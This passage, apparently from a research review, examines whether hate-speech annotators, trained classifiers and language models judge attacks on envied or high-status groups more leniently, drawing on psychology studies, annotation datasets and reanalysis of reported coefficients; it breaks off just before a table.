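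The theory has had one large replication. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a study in which an adult or a baby knocks over a tray of glasses and injures the other. The 8,002 participants thought an adult victim would feel less pain than a baby (4.66 against 5.44 out of 7). The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 in the original sample of 69. The *Moral typecasting* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt.

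That result is reliable, but people may think babies are more sensitive than adults for reasons unrelated to moral roles, and the study compares individuals, not groups. Xiao, in *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, described the original studies as underpowered (too small to detect such effects dependably) and planned to repeat them with groups as well as individuals.

Gray and Wegner note that they mostly asked participants to compare two people directly, partly because pretests had shown that some of the effects were harder to detect without a comparison. Annotators usually judge one post at a time, so an effect that appears in a direct comparison could be too small to notice in ordinary labelling.

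Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, dispute part of the theory. Gray and Wegner had measured agency mostly by asking about blame, praise and intention, but Khamitov and colleagues asked about abilities such as planning. In their first study, 60 Americans read about a man who either mugged people, worked in retail or gave food and shelter to others. Across this and five further studies, one of them about corporations, participants rated harmful agents as having less agency than neutral or kind ones. They also thought harmful agents had less moral standing, a measure that includes how much someone deserves protection from harm.

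The two accounts disagree about how people see a wrongdoer's mind, but both suggest why a reader who believes an accusation might care less about the accused. The second account may not extend to envious stereotypes, which portray a group as capable. Khamitov and colleagues found that participants inferred a lack of agency mainly from the harmful behaviour itself. People have less reason to infer this from a patient, well-planned scheme, so the schemer may also lose less moral standing.

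*Moral Typecasting* treats morality as a matter between two parties. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) also objects on philosophical grounds, arguing that this definition is far too narrow to cover all of morality or moral psychology. A hateful post, for example, has an author, a target and an audience, and much of the harm may come from what the audience does later. An annotator who considers only whether the author has hurt the target will miss that harm.

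Other researchers have applied typecasting to groups with status or power. The review *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* uses it to explain why people find it easier to picture men as perpetrators than as victims. It also allows that people may simply have noticed that men and women differ in how often they inflict harm. *Doctors are seen as godlike* (2020) raises a similar concern that people might neglect the well-being of those they admire because they see them as saintly. Doctors and men both have high status, but neither case requires a conspiracy theory to explain it, and neither shows how people see an envied minority.

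### Less sympathy for the envied

Typecasting is about whom people see as able to suffer, but researchers have also studied whether people care about that suffering. In *Stereotypes and schadenfreude*, Cikara and Fiske used the stereotype content model to examine whether an envious stereotype alone was enough to make people enjoy a group's bad luck.

Participants read about misfortunes happening to members of different groups. They felt least bad when the victim belonged to a high-status, competitive group. They also smiled more, according to sensors that recorded their facial muscle activity. The smiles are useful evidence because few people will admit in a questionnaire that they enjoy someone's suffering. The pleasure faded when the researchers changed what participants knew about an envied group's status and competitiveness. In another experiment, participants were more willing to endorse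 harming members of envied groups than members of other groups.

These findings fit the warmth-competence map more closely than any others in this area. New information can reduce the pleasure, which suggests that it depends on what people believe about a group rather than on a fixed dislike.

However, the evidence is limited. *Empathic responses to social targets* notes that the few earlier studies of empathy across the four stereotypes had very small samples. In two of them, people felt worst when something bad happened to a warm but incompetent person and least bad when it happened to a cold but competent one. Reactions to cold, incompetent people and warm, competent people fell in between. Other researchers reported a simpler pattern, in which people have more empathy for those they see as warm. If only warmth mattered, people would feel equally little sympathy for envied and despised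 groups, and annotators would have no special reason to neglect the envied ones.

Reacting to a misfortune is also very different from judging a hateful post. Someone can smile when a rich man steps in a puddle and still think it wrong to post lies about his religion. Annotators applying moderation rules make the second kind of judgement. Weak sympathy might make them less alert to an attack, or slower to give its target the benefit of the doubt, but Cikara and Fiske did not test this.

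### When a stereotype sounds like praise

Someone who repeats a positive stereotype, such as that Asian Americans are good at mathematics, probably means it kindly. Siy and Cheryan argue in *Prejudice Masquerading as Praise* (2016) that people may not recognise such remarks as prejudice because they sound favourable. An annotator looking for hostility therefore seems likely to overlook them.

The people being praised often react differently. In *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (2013), Siy and Cheryan exposed women and American-born Asian Americans to positive stereotypes about their own group, such as that all Asians are good at maths. Both groups disliked the speaker more than participants who heard no stereotype did. The Asian Americans also reported more anger and annoyance. People reacted worse the more a remark made them feel depersonalised, meaning seen as an example of their group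 instead of as themselves.

A small difference in wording can change how people react to a remark. In another experiment, a man told women that they had done really well on a maths test, or that they had done really well "for a woman". The second version made the women angrier and more inclined to attack or avoid him, although both versions described the same good result.

Targets may also infer an insult that the speaker has not voiced. In the 2016 paper, Asian American men heard a positive stereotype about either their race ("Asians are ambitious") or their gender ("Men are ambitious"). Those who heard the racial version were more likely to suspect that the speaker also thought they were bad drivers or spoke poor English, while those who heard the gender version were more likely to suspect that he thought they were aggressive or dominant. Because the adjective was the same in both versions,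 the men must have drawn on other stereotypes they knew about each group.

Outsiders who have rarely been the target of the "model minority" stereotype may read a post about hardworking Asians as a compliment and miss the harm. This could help explain why Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. But the texts in that study were not limited to compliments, so its support for this explanation is only suggestive.

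Members of a stereotyped group also differ in how they react to the same stereotype. Siy and Cheryan found that a positive stereotype made Asian Americans born in the United States and those born elsewhere feel equally depersonalised, but among those born elsewhere this feeling did not predict a negative reaction. They suggest that East Asian cultures place more value on interdependence, so being addressed as a member of a group is less offensive. A platform that asks "Asian annotators" whether a remark is harmful might therefore get different answers depending on where the annotators grew up.

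A positive stereotype can even help its target. In one experiment, Asian Americans who answered questions about their family history before a maths test did better than those who received no reminder of their ethnicity and those whom the researchers openly reminded of the stereotype. *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* (Czopp, Kay and Cheryan, 2015), a review, therefore treats the effects as dependent on who states the stereotype, how they state it and in which culture.

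An annotator who passes "Asians are good at maths" has not clearly made a mistake, because the remark can annoy and diminish people but hardly any hate-speech policy would prohibit it. Praise matters more to moderation when a post uses it to support an accusation, for instance by saying that a group is brilliant and that this is how it took over the universities. The praise might distract an annotator from the accusation, or it might have no effect because the accusation is the most noticeable thing in the sentence. None of the experiments on positive stereotypes paired a compliment with a charge of conspiracy, so they do not show which happens.

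### The case for going easier on attacks against the powerful

So far, leniency has looked like an error of perception. Many people would defend it as a considered view. They think that comedians should "punch up", and that a joke about billionaires is a different thing from a joke about homeless people. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hate-speech rules exist to prevent harm.
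2. Hateful words do most harm when they add to a disadvantage that their targets already suffer.
3. A powerful group has no such disadvantage and can protect itself.
4. The group under attack is powerful.
5. So the attack does less harm, and moderators should treat it more leniently.

The first premise has scholarly support. In *Hate Speech*, Ruscher (2024) defines hate speech as expression that attacks, degrades or vilifies people for their social identity. She focuses on identities that a society's dominant groups devalue, and on speech likely to promote or legitimise violence, discrimination and oppression. Anyone who thinks contempt for a whole people is wrong in itself will reject the premise. Rules like Meta's also conflict with it in effect, because they protect characteristics such as race regardless of which group has more power.

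The second premise is probably the strongest. Some philosophers hold that a slur can be a tool of oppression because it draws on past or present mistreatment and helps sustain it. When a landlord uses a slur for a group that landlords have long turned away, the word carries a credible threat, but an insult about bankers won't stop a banker from getting a mortgage. Treating the two alike also has a drawback, since a rule that protected powerful people from ridicule would give them a way to silence their critics.

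The third premise infers too much about individuals from the status of their group. A group can hold a large share of senior jobs while individual members still face assault on the street, and a shopkeeper is not protected by the average wealth of people who share his religion. A congregation may be able to pay for guards outside its place of worship, but if it needs them, its members are not safe.

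The fourth premise causes the most trouble in practice. A moderator rarely knows how much power a group has. She usually knows only its reputation, and a reputation for power can be false, as it was for German Jews under the Nazis. Worse, a conspiracy post supplies the premise itself by claiming that some group secretly runs the country. If the moderator accepts that claim and follows the argument, she will go easy on the post, and the more power it attributes to the group, the milder the attack will seem to her.

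Survey evidence suggests that people see powerful groups as less vulnerable to harm. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions…*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues asked 932 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various targets were to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. Authorities, state troopers and corporate leaders averaged 2.45, compared with 3.87 for undocumented immigrants, Muslims and transgender people.

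These ratings also correlate with moral judgements. In another of their studies, participants judged stories about, for example, a florist who refuses to work with a gay couple and state troopers who lose their jobs for using excessive force. Participants found the treatment more immoral when they thought the targets were more vulnerable. Vulnerability ratings explained about 10% of the variation in these judgements beyond what participants' politics explained. Liberals tended to see groups as either very vulnerable or very invulnerable, while conservatives saw smaller differences. Two annotators who both judge posts by harm could therefore still disagree about a post because they have different ideas about who can be harmed.

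The "powerful" groups in this survey were people with an office or a job that carries authority, not ethnic or religious minorities with a reputation for influence. The survey therefore doesn't show that Americans think Jewish or Asian people are safe, and most probably don't after years of news about attacks on both groups.

The argument also conflates two kinds of harm, since an insult can both hurt the people who hear it and encourage others to act against them. Henry and colleagues' participants predicted hurt feelings, and a high-status group may well suffer less in that respect. But much of the harm from a conspiracy theory comes through the people who believe it. If Glick's account of scapegoating is right, seeing a group as powerful raises the risk of violence against it, even if its members are expected to take less offence.

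The argument that attacks on high-status groups are less harmful is sound for politicians, corporations and the very rich, but not for minorities whose power is largely rumoured. Anyone can check the power of the first three, and hate-speech rules mostly don't cover them anyway. Whether a group's identity is devalued, which Ruscher emphasises, is a better guide to harm than its perceived status, because a group can be envied and devalued at once.

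### From reactions to labels

The mechanisms lead to different predictions about which posts annotators will underrate. The table lists these predictions for three combinations of group and accusation. They are extrapolations, because the participants in the experiments were not moderating content.

| Reason for leniency | High-status group called stupid | High-status group accused of scheming | Low-status group accused of scheming |
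|---|---|---|---|
| Target won't mind | Lenient | Lenient | Not lenient |
| Wrongdoers don't look like victims | Not lenient | Lenient if the reader believes it | Lenient if the reader believes it |
| Little sympathy for envied groups | Lenient | Lenient | Not lenient |
| Stereotype sounds like praise | Not lenient | Lenient if the praise distracts the reader | Lenient if the praise distracts the reader |

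A dataset of only conspiracy posts about high-status groups can't distinguish between these four explanations, because they all predict that annotators will be somewhat lenient. The other two columns are more informative. If annotators are also lenient toward posts calling a high-status group stupid, the cause is more likely to be the group's status than anything about the accusation.

The experiments also measured reactions that differ from moderation labels. Henry and colleagues asked participants to rate single words, Siy and Cheryan measured reactions to single remarks, and Gray and Wegner asked about cut feet and scraped hands. No participants sorted posts into hateful and harmless under a written policy. This matters because Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can lead annotators with different private views to the same label.

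Even if annotators judge attacks on high-status groups less harmful, their labels may not change. An annotator can find a slur for white people much less offensive than a slur for Black people and still label both as hateful, because both are above her threshold for flagging a post. Leniency changes a label only when a post is close to that threshold. A politely worded post that accuses a group of secretly running things, without using a slur, is more likely to be close to it than the slurs Henry and colleagues studied.

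## How annotators label posts about groups they see as competent

Davani and colleagues have come closest to testing the hypothesis on real moderation work. One of their studies used members of the public and another used trained annotators' labels, and the two had opposite results for perceived competence.

### What 857 Americans did with 56 posts

The posts came from the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that trained annotators had already labelled. Davani and colleagues chose the eight groups that posts in the corpus target most often: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. For each group, they picked seven posts that mentioned it and that the trained annotators had disagreed about.

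The researchers recruited 1,228 American adults and dropped 371 who failed basic checks, which included labelling two openly violent test posts correctly. About half of the remaining 857 were Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated a typical member of each group on 8-point scales for intelligence, friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness. The intelligence rating measured competence, and the average of the other three measured warmth. Participants then labelled the 56 posts using a short definition of hate speech as text that attacks a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred.

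Each extra point of perceived competence went with 3% more hate labels. Perceived warmth had no significant effect. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, but the effect is small. The statistical model is multiplicative, so the largest difference it allows is between someone who gives a group the lowest rating and someone who gives it the highest, seven points apart:

exp(0.03 × 7) = exp(0.21) ≈ 1.23

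Participants would flag 23% more posts about a group if they rated it at the top of the competence scale rather than the bottom, or between about 14% and 34% more allowing for sampling error. A participant who would flag three of the seven posts about a group she rated at the bottom would flag 3.7 if she rated it at the top. Few real comparisons are that extreme. Participants on average rated Jews 1.9 points more competent than communists, which corresponds to about 6% more labels. When Davani and colleagues included the 371 people they had excluded, the coefficient fell from 0.03 to 0.02, which lowers the difference between the top and bottom of the scale from 23% to 15%.

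They also estimated each participant's tendency to flag posts, using a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. The model treats the log-odds of a hate label as the participant's tendency minus a score for how harmless the post looks. The tendency rose by 0.07 for each point of competence, or 0.49 across the whole scale. That would raise a 50% chance of flagging a post to 62%, an effect about as large as the 23%.

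The effect is probably smaller for ordinary posts, because the trained annotators had disagreed on all 56 of these, and nearly everyone would agree on how to label many others.

Davani and colleagues explain the result with the BIAS map, a model in which people neglect groups they see as incompetent. Participants may therefore have ignored attacks on such groups. But in the same model, people actively defend groups they see as warm, and flagging a hateful post seems at least as much like defending a group as like not neglecting it. If so, warmth should have predicted the labels too.

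### What the trained annotators did

For their second study, Davani and colleagues used the whole corpus, which 18 trained annotators had given 91,967 labels, at least three per post. The outcome was now each post's majority label. These annotators had not rated any groups, so the researchers estimated stereotypes of each group's competence and warmth from word embeddings built from English Wikipedia. For each of 63 group names, they calculated the average cosine similarity to 192 words about competence and, separately, to 184 words about warmth. The competence scores ran from −0.03 to 0.22, with an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and "man" scored highest.

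Only 5,535 posts mentioned any of the names. Among these, the closer a group's name was to the competence words, the less likely the post was to have a hate label (β = −7.77, p = 0.025). Warmth again had no significant effect. The coefficient looks enormous because it describes a difference of one full unit of similarity, four times the distance between the highest and lowest scores. A difference of 0.1 is more realistic. It is 2.5 standard deviations, or roughly the gap between "Black" and "woman":

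exp(−7.77 × 0.1) = exp(−0.777) ≈ 0.46

So the odds of a hate label fall by a little more than half. If 20% of the posts naming the lower-scoring group had a hate label, roughly 10% of those naming the higher-scoring group would. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds multiplier runs from about 0.23 to 0.91, so the odds could fall by as much as 77% or as little as 9%.

Taken at face value, this is the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

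### Why the two answers differ

One of the two explanations Davani and colleagues offer is that the annotators differed. The trained ones were psychology undergraduates working as research assistants, mostly young and liberal. They had read a coding manual and passed a test on about thirty messages, and their training had emphasised what hate speech does to marginalised groups. That may have made them more alert to attacks on groups stereotyped as incompetent.

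The other explanation is that the posts differed. The first study had seven posts for every group, but the full corpus contains whatever Gab's users chose to write. If they wrote more hateful posts about Black people than about women, fair annotators would produce the same coefficient. Davani and colleagues adjusted for how often each group's name appears and the result barely changed (β = −7.96), but this adjustment doesn't account for how often people attack each group. This explanation weakens the hypothesis more, because it means the second study may not have found any leniency.

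The averages that Davani and colleagues publish for the eight groups suggest a further reason, which is that the two studies did not measure the same thing. In this table all scores run from 1 to 8, and the last column contains the embedding scores converted to that scale:

| Group | Competence, rated by participants | Warmth, rated by participants | Competence, from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
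| Jews | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Women | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Gay people | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Muslims | 7.0 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Black people | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Immigrants | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Liberals | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Communists | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The two competence measures are almost uncorrelated across the eight groups, with a correlation of −0.07. (The paper labels this figure as the correlation between competence and warmth, apparently by mistake.) Two studies that each use a different one of these measures can therefore easily get results with opposite signs without contradicting each other.

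Participants rated Jews the most competent of the eight groups, as Americans do in other surveys, but the embeddings put them slightly below the average for all 63 names. If the trained annotators had been unusually lenient about antisemitic posts, this would have counted in the second study as leniency towards a group of below-average competence, and would have moved the coefficient in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts. The association in the second study therefore can't be evidence that annotators miss attacks on Jews because Jews seem capable.

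### Competent, but not cold

The table also shows that neither study is a good test of envious stereotypes. Participants rated all eight groups above the midpoint of 4.5 for both competence and warmth, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91 across the groups. Jews, the classic example of an envied group, were rated among the warmest, so on average participants saw none of the groups as competent but cold. The analysis also estimated the effects of competence and warmth separately, with no term for the combination of high competence and low warmth.

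The eight groups did not include white people, men, Asians or the rich. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives Asians and the rich as examples of groups stereotyped as competent but not warm, so the researchers knew of better candidates. They chose groups by how often posts in the corpus target them, which is sensible for studying hate speech in general but leaves out most of the groups the hypothesis is about.

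The first study measured competence with a single question about intelligence, and none of the four questions was about power, honesty or scheming. Someone who believes that Jews control the banks might answer the intelligence question the same way as someone who has clever Jewish friends, but the two would probably label a conspiracy post very differently.

Some of the printed ratings are also hard to believe. The average competence rating for Jews is 7.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3. On a scale that stops at 8, that requires about 95% of participants to choose the top answer and most of the rest to choose an answer near the bottom. Opinion may be that polarised, or the scale may have had more points than the paper reports, in which case the 23% maximum would need recalculating.

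Participants in this survey gave their own opinions, which is unusual for a survey of stereotypes. The statistical model gives each participant and each group a separate baseline, so the 3% comes largely from people who disagree about the same group. They disagreed most about communists and liberals, whose competence ratings each had a standard deviation of 2.0. A Republican who thinks liberals are stupid and doesn't flag attacks on them would contribute to the result, but party loyalty explains her behaviour at least as well as a stereotype about competence. A Muslim who thinks highly of Muslims and flags more attacks on them would also contribute. The models that Davani and colleagues describe do not adjust for participants' politics or identity.

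Both studies rely on posts that mention a group, but a post can do that without attacking the group. Someone may name Jews to defend them, or name white people while attacking immigrants. The second study's 5,535 posts contained 7,550 mentions, so many named more than one group. The analysis counted each mention separately, and a post that praised men and insulted women would have counted as a hateful post for both groups.

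Davani and colleagues also found that participants disagreed less about groups they rated as competent. Each additional point of perceived competence reduced the odds of disagreement by about 25%. But their definition of disagreement, both in words and as a formula, counts the share of other participants with whom a person *agreed*. If they calculated it as written, participants disagreed more about groups they saw as competent. An error in the write-up seems more likely, because the second study used a different formula that does count disagreeing pairs, and annotators in that study also agreed more about groups with high competence scores. Still, the 25% figure needs to be checked against the code before anyone relies on it.

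The 3% result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. People who thought a group more intelligent did not let more attacks on it through and, if anything, let through fewer. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the posts were not selected for accusations of scheming, and that under a definition requiring incitement, participants could reasonably have let such accusations through whatever they thought of the group.

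### Annotators' attitudes

Specific beliefs about a group may influence labels more than a general opinion of the group's intelligence does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard scale measuring resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

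The higher people scored on that scale, the less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57) they found the anti-Black posts. The second correlation means that the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Other attitudes mattered as well:

| Annotator's attitude or politics | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Believes hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
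| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |
| Believes offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Resents minorities or denies inequality | −0.57 |

Being Black made less difference to the ratings. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Those averages are fairly high for posts without slurs, so polite wording alone does not stop most people from noticing prejudice.

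Sap and colleagues then ran a study closer to ordinary annotation, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The link with racist beliefs remained but was weaker. The researchers had cut each attitude scale to one question, which made the measure noisier, and the posts were more varied.

These findings concern a group that Americans do not generally stereotype as powerful. They still bear on the hypothesis, because a person who denies that a group suffers any disadvantage presumably thinks its members can look after themselves. Henry and colleagues' participants made a similar assumption about well-paid developers, whom they expected to be unbothered by a slur. In both cases the raters seem to be judging the target's situation as well as the words. If so, their labels depend on how protected they think a group is, which will vary between annotators far more than the group's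 average position on a map suggests.

The same annotator can be too lenient about attacks on a group and too strict about its members' own speech. In the second study, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberals did, although Sap and colleagues had not selected those posts for prejudice.

### Annotators who belong to the target group

Much of the evidence on annotators' identity comes from one dataset, described in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, 2022). It contains about 50,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, and records which of 42 subgroups each comment targets and which of 40 subgroups its annotators belong to. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on topics ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide.

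Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers with an extended Rasch model:

log(p_k ÷ p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator picks one answer rather than the next milder one. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is (genocide is more extreme than disrespect), α is the annotator's severity, and τ_k allows for some answers being rarer than others. The name "severity" is misleading because an annotator with a high α is less inclined to see hate.

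The researchers estimated α separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people, using 4,276 Black or white annotators who had rated both. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Annotators' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation also made a difference, with liberals more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people. But for most individual annotators, the difference between the two estimates was not significant.

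The method estimates how hateful a comment is, θ, from the annotators' own answers. It can therefore detect that one set of annotators is more lenient than another, but not a leniency they all share. If all of them were too lenient about attacks on white people, those comments would get lower values of θ. So the 0.97 can't prove that white annotators treat attacks on white people, a high-status group, as seriously as attacks on Black people.

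Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, examined the same corpus more broadly, with 135,556 labels from 8,472 people. They compared annotators who had a given trait with those who didn't, on comments about the same target, and measured the balance of their disagreements:

intensity = (harsher labels − milder labels) ÷ (harsher labels + milder labels)

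An intensity of 1 means that annotators with the trait gave the harsher label every time they disagreed with those without it. When annotators judged comments about their own group, 16 of 29 traits made a significant difference. Members were harsher than outsiders for ten of these traits and milder for six. Most intensities were between −0.25 and 0.25. So belonging to the target group tends to make people stricter, but only mildly and with many exceptions.

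In one of their results, non-binary annotators and some transgender annotators gave milder labels than others did to comments attacking straight people. This looks like leniency towards attacks on a high-status group, and those annotators may think that such comments do little harm. The comparison can't show whose labels were more accurate, and it doesn't separate accusations of scheming from other attacks.

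The effect of identity is even smaller on everyday comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) asked African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither to rate the same 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people. The control raters' odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.94 times those of the African American raters and 0.91 times those of the LGBTQ raters. The control raters were slightly more likely than the African American raters to call a comment an insult, and the two groups did not differ significantly on overall toxicity.

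With 382,500 ratings, even trivial differences become statistically significant, but the design may have hidden some larger ones. All raters had first passed a screening test with explained answers, which probably excluded people with unusual standards. The researchers also limited likely toxic comments to 30% to spare the raters. Even so, for about one comment in eight, the average ratings of a specialised pool and the controls differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, with the specialised pool sometimes higher and sometimes lower. These disputed comments mentioned an identity more often than the undisputed ones (71% against about 50%).

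The studies of attitudes and identity make Davani and colleagues' 3% look less surprising. Annotators respond differently to different groups, depending on their politics, their resentments and sometimes whether they belong to the group themselves, and a single rating of intelligence captures little of that.

### Language models as annotators

A moderation team that lacks certain kinds of annotators might ask a language model to imitate them. Giorgi and colleagues tested this with four small models from 2023 and 2024. They told each model a human annotator's age, race, religion and other traits, then had it label the post that person had labelled. In the model they examined most closely, the assigned traits made a significant difference for 65 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target, compared with 900 for the humans. In the 36 cases where both showed a bias, the model's bias was almost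 unrelated to the human bias (r = −0.105). The other three models did no better. Describing an annotator to these models did not reproduce that annotator's judgement, though newer models might imitate people more successfully.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine larger models without assigned identities, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which their developers have since replaced. The models answered the corpus's ten questions about 5,990 comments. Sachdeva and Boudol held the human estimates of each comment's hatefulness fixed and used the Rasch model to estimate how readily each language model rated comments as hateful, in general and for particular targets.

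All nine saw hate more readily than the median human annotator. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be closer to human thresholds (r = 0.52). The target made a significant difference in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group:

- For comments about Muslims, every model had a lower threshold than its general strictness would predict.
- For comments about Jews, most models had a lower threshold.
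- For comments about gay people, most had a higher one.
- For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower one.

Perceived competence does not explain this ordering. Americans rate Jews as highly competent and Arabs as much less so, yet the models were extra strict about comments on both Jews and Muslims. The hypothesis predicts that models would be too lenient about comments on Jews, but they were stricter than people. The human scores may be wrong, however. A model could look too strict because it overreacts to the word "Jewish" or because it correctly rates antisemitic comments that annotators underrate.

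Sachdeva and Boudol read individual comments and found that the models tended to overreact, calling a comment hate speech whenever negative language appeared near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes this. On more extreme questions, such as whether a comment is dehumanising, the models read comments too literally. When a commenter swore at an immigrant about learning the language, 65% of people called the comment dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Annotators with both habits would probably catch a rude accusation of conspiracy but might miss a calm one that leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

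The questionnaire also fits contemptuous stereotypes better than envious ones. One of the ten questions is whether the comment presents the group as inferior or superior. Higher scores always mean more hateful, so "inferior" presumably scores higher. A comment that says a group is cunning enough to run the world's banks could then score as *less* hateful on that question than one that says nothing about ability. None of the other nine questions covers dishonesty or secret control. An annotator who recognises the accusation can still mark the comment as insulting or as hate speech, but the questionnaire's design makes the overall score slightly lower for envious content, whether a person or a model answers the questions.

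A better test would need posts whose harm lies in what they imply. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) sets out an experiment on annotators' lived experience that uses such posts. They contain no slurs, calls for harm or direct dehumanisation, and the researchers chose only posts that a member of the target group would plausibly understand differently from an outsider. Annotators rate the harm on a five-point scale and explain their answer in at least 50 words. Those in the control condition disclose their identity only after they finish, so the question can't influence their labels. The researchers chose the hardest cases, and they warn that any effect will be larger than on ordinary posts. The same design could test the hypothesis about envious stereotypes directly if it included several accusations made against every group and a survey of how warm, competent and powerful the annotators think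 each group is. The written explanations might show whether an annotator who gave an accusation a low harm rating had failed to notice it, thought it harmless or believed it.

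## How classifiers and moderation services score different target groups

A classifier trained on people's labels can copy their leniency, but it can also make mistakes that no annotator made. In the last part of their research, Davani and colleagues trained classifiers on the labelled Gab posts and checked whether the errors varied with the warmth and competence scores they had calculated for each group's name.

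### Errors in three trained classifiers

They used BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that worked here from weighted word counts. They trained each one 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. An error was any answer that differed from the annotators' majority label. In this table, a negative coefficient means fewer errors about groups with higher scores:

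| Type of error and group score | BERT | RoBERTa | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, by competence | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| False positives, by warmth | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| False negatives, by competence | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| False negatives, by warmth | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

RoBERTa, BERT and the SVM all produced fewer false positives for groups with higher warmth and competence scores. If this were because they flag text about competent groups less readily, they should also miss more of the hate aimed at those groups. RoBERTa did miss more, but BERT and the SVM missed less.

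The false-negative rates are hard to interpret because their stated denominator is all posts naming a group, including those that aren't hateful. In this corpus, posts about groups with higher competence scores had fewer hate labels, which alone would lower the false-negative coefficients. The negative coefficients for BERT and the SVM therefore don't show that these classifiers miss a smaller share of the hate aimed at those groups. RoBERTa's positive coefficient is harder to dismiss because the difference in hate labels would push it the other way.

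A rough calculation suggests that even BERT's result could hide some leniency. The published figure is a product of two things:

missed posts ÷ all posts = (hateful posts ÷ all posts) × (missed posts ÷ hateful posts)

If two groups' competence scores differ by 0.1 and 20% of posts about the lower-scoring group are hateful, the central estimate from the majority labels implies about 10% for the higher-scoring group. If BERT missed the same proportion of hateful posts about both groups, missed hateful posts as a share of all posts would be half as large for the higher-scoring group. The paper doesn't make clear what unit its coefficients use, but even if one point means one standard deviation, which gives the largest effect, that share is only 22% smaller. BERT would then have missed about one and a half times as large a proportion of the hateful posts about the higher-scoring group as of those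 about the lower-scoring group (0.78 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.56).

That estimate is very imprecise, though. At the weak end of its range, 18.5% of the posts about the more competent group would be hateful, and BERT would have missed a slightly smaller share of them. Davani and colleagues may also have used a different denominator from the one they describe. They gave BERT a false-positive figure of 1.00 for "bisexual" and explained that it always flagged harmless posts naming bisexuals, which suggests they divided by harmless posts only.

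The significance tests also look stronger than they should, because each post was in about 20 of the 100 test sets. Each classifier's 553,300 predictions therefore cover only 27,665 posts, and the competence scores cover only 63 group names. None of the classifiers was very accurate. BERT and RoBERTa averaged 48% and the SVM 35% on the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that were correct.

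The false positives are the more dependable result, because the denominator problem would, if anything, weaken it. But the competence scores come from word embeddings and place Jews slightly below average, so the pattern is weak evidence of how classifiers treat groups that Americans actually envy.

### When a group's name raises the score

One cause of false positives is keyword bias, in which a group's name raises the score whatever the sentence says about the group. Researchers have known about it since at least 2018, when Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed that models trained on online posts tended to classify "I am gay" as hate speech. If most training posts containing "gay" are hateful, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of hate.

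Some training data is lopsided in this way. Hartmann and colleagues selected sentences from HateXplain that contained neutral names for groups. Annotators had labelled as hateful 97% of the sentences naming Muslims, 89% of those naming Jews and 63% of those naming Asians. A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat "Muslim" and "Jewish" as stronger signs of hate than "Asian", even if it learned nothing about competence.

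*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) measured keyword bias with 333 sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. It tested Perspective, the research classifiers HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta built to screen what people and chatbots write. All of them gave higher scores when the sentence named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it named women or disabled people. The largest effect was in ToxDect-roberta, which its developers had trained to reduce such biases. It scored sentences about Black people 33.9 percentage points higher than the typical version of the same sentence.

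Jin and colleagues then tried more realistic sentences, written by a language model. These are the shares of hateful sentences that Perspective and the larger Llama Guard missed:

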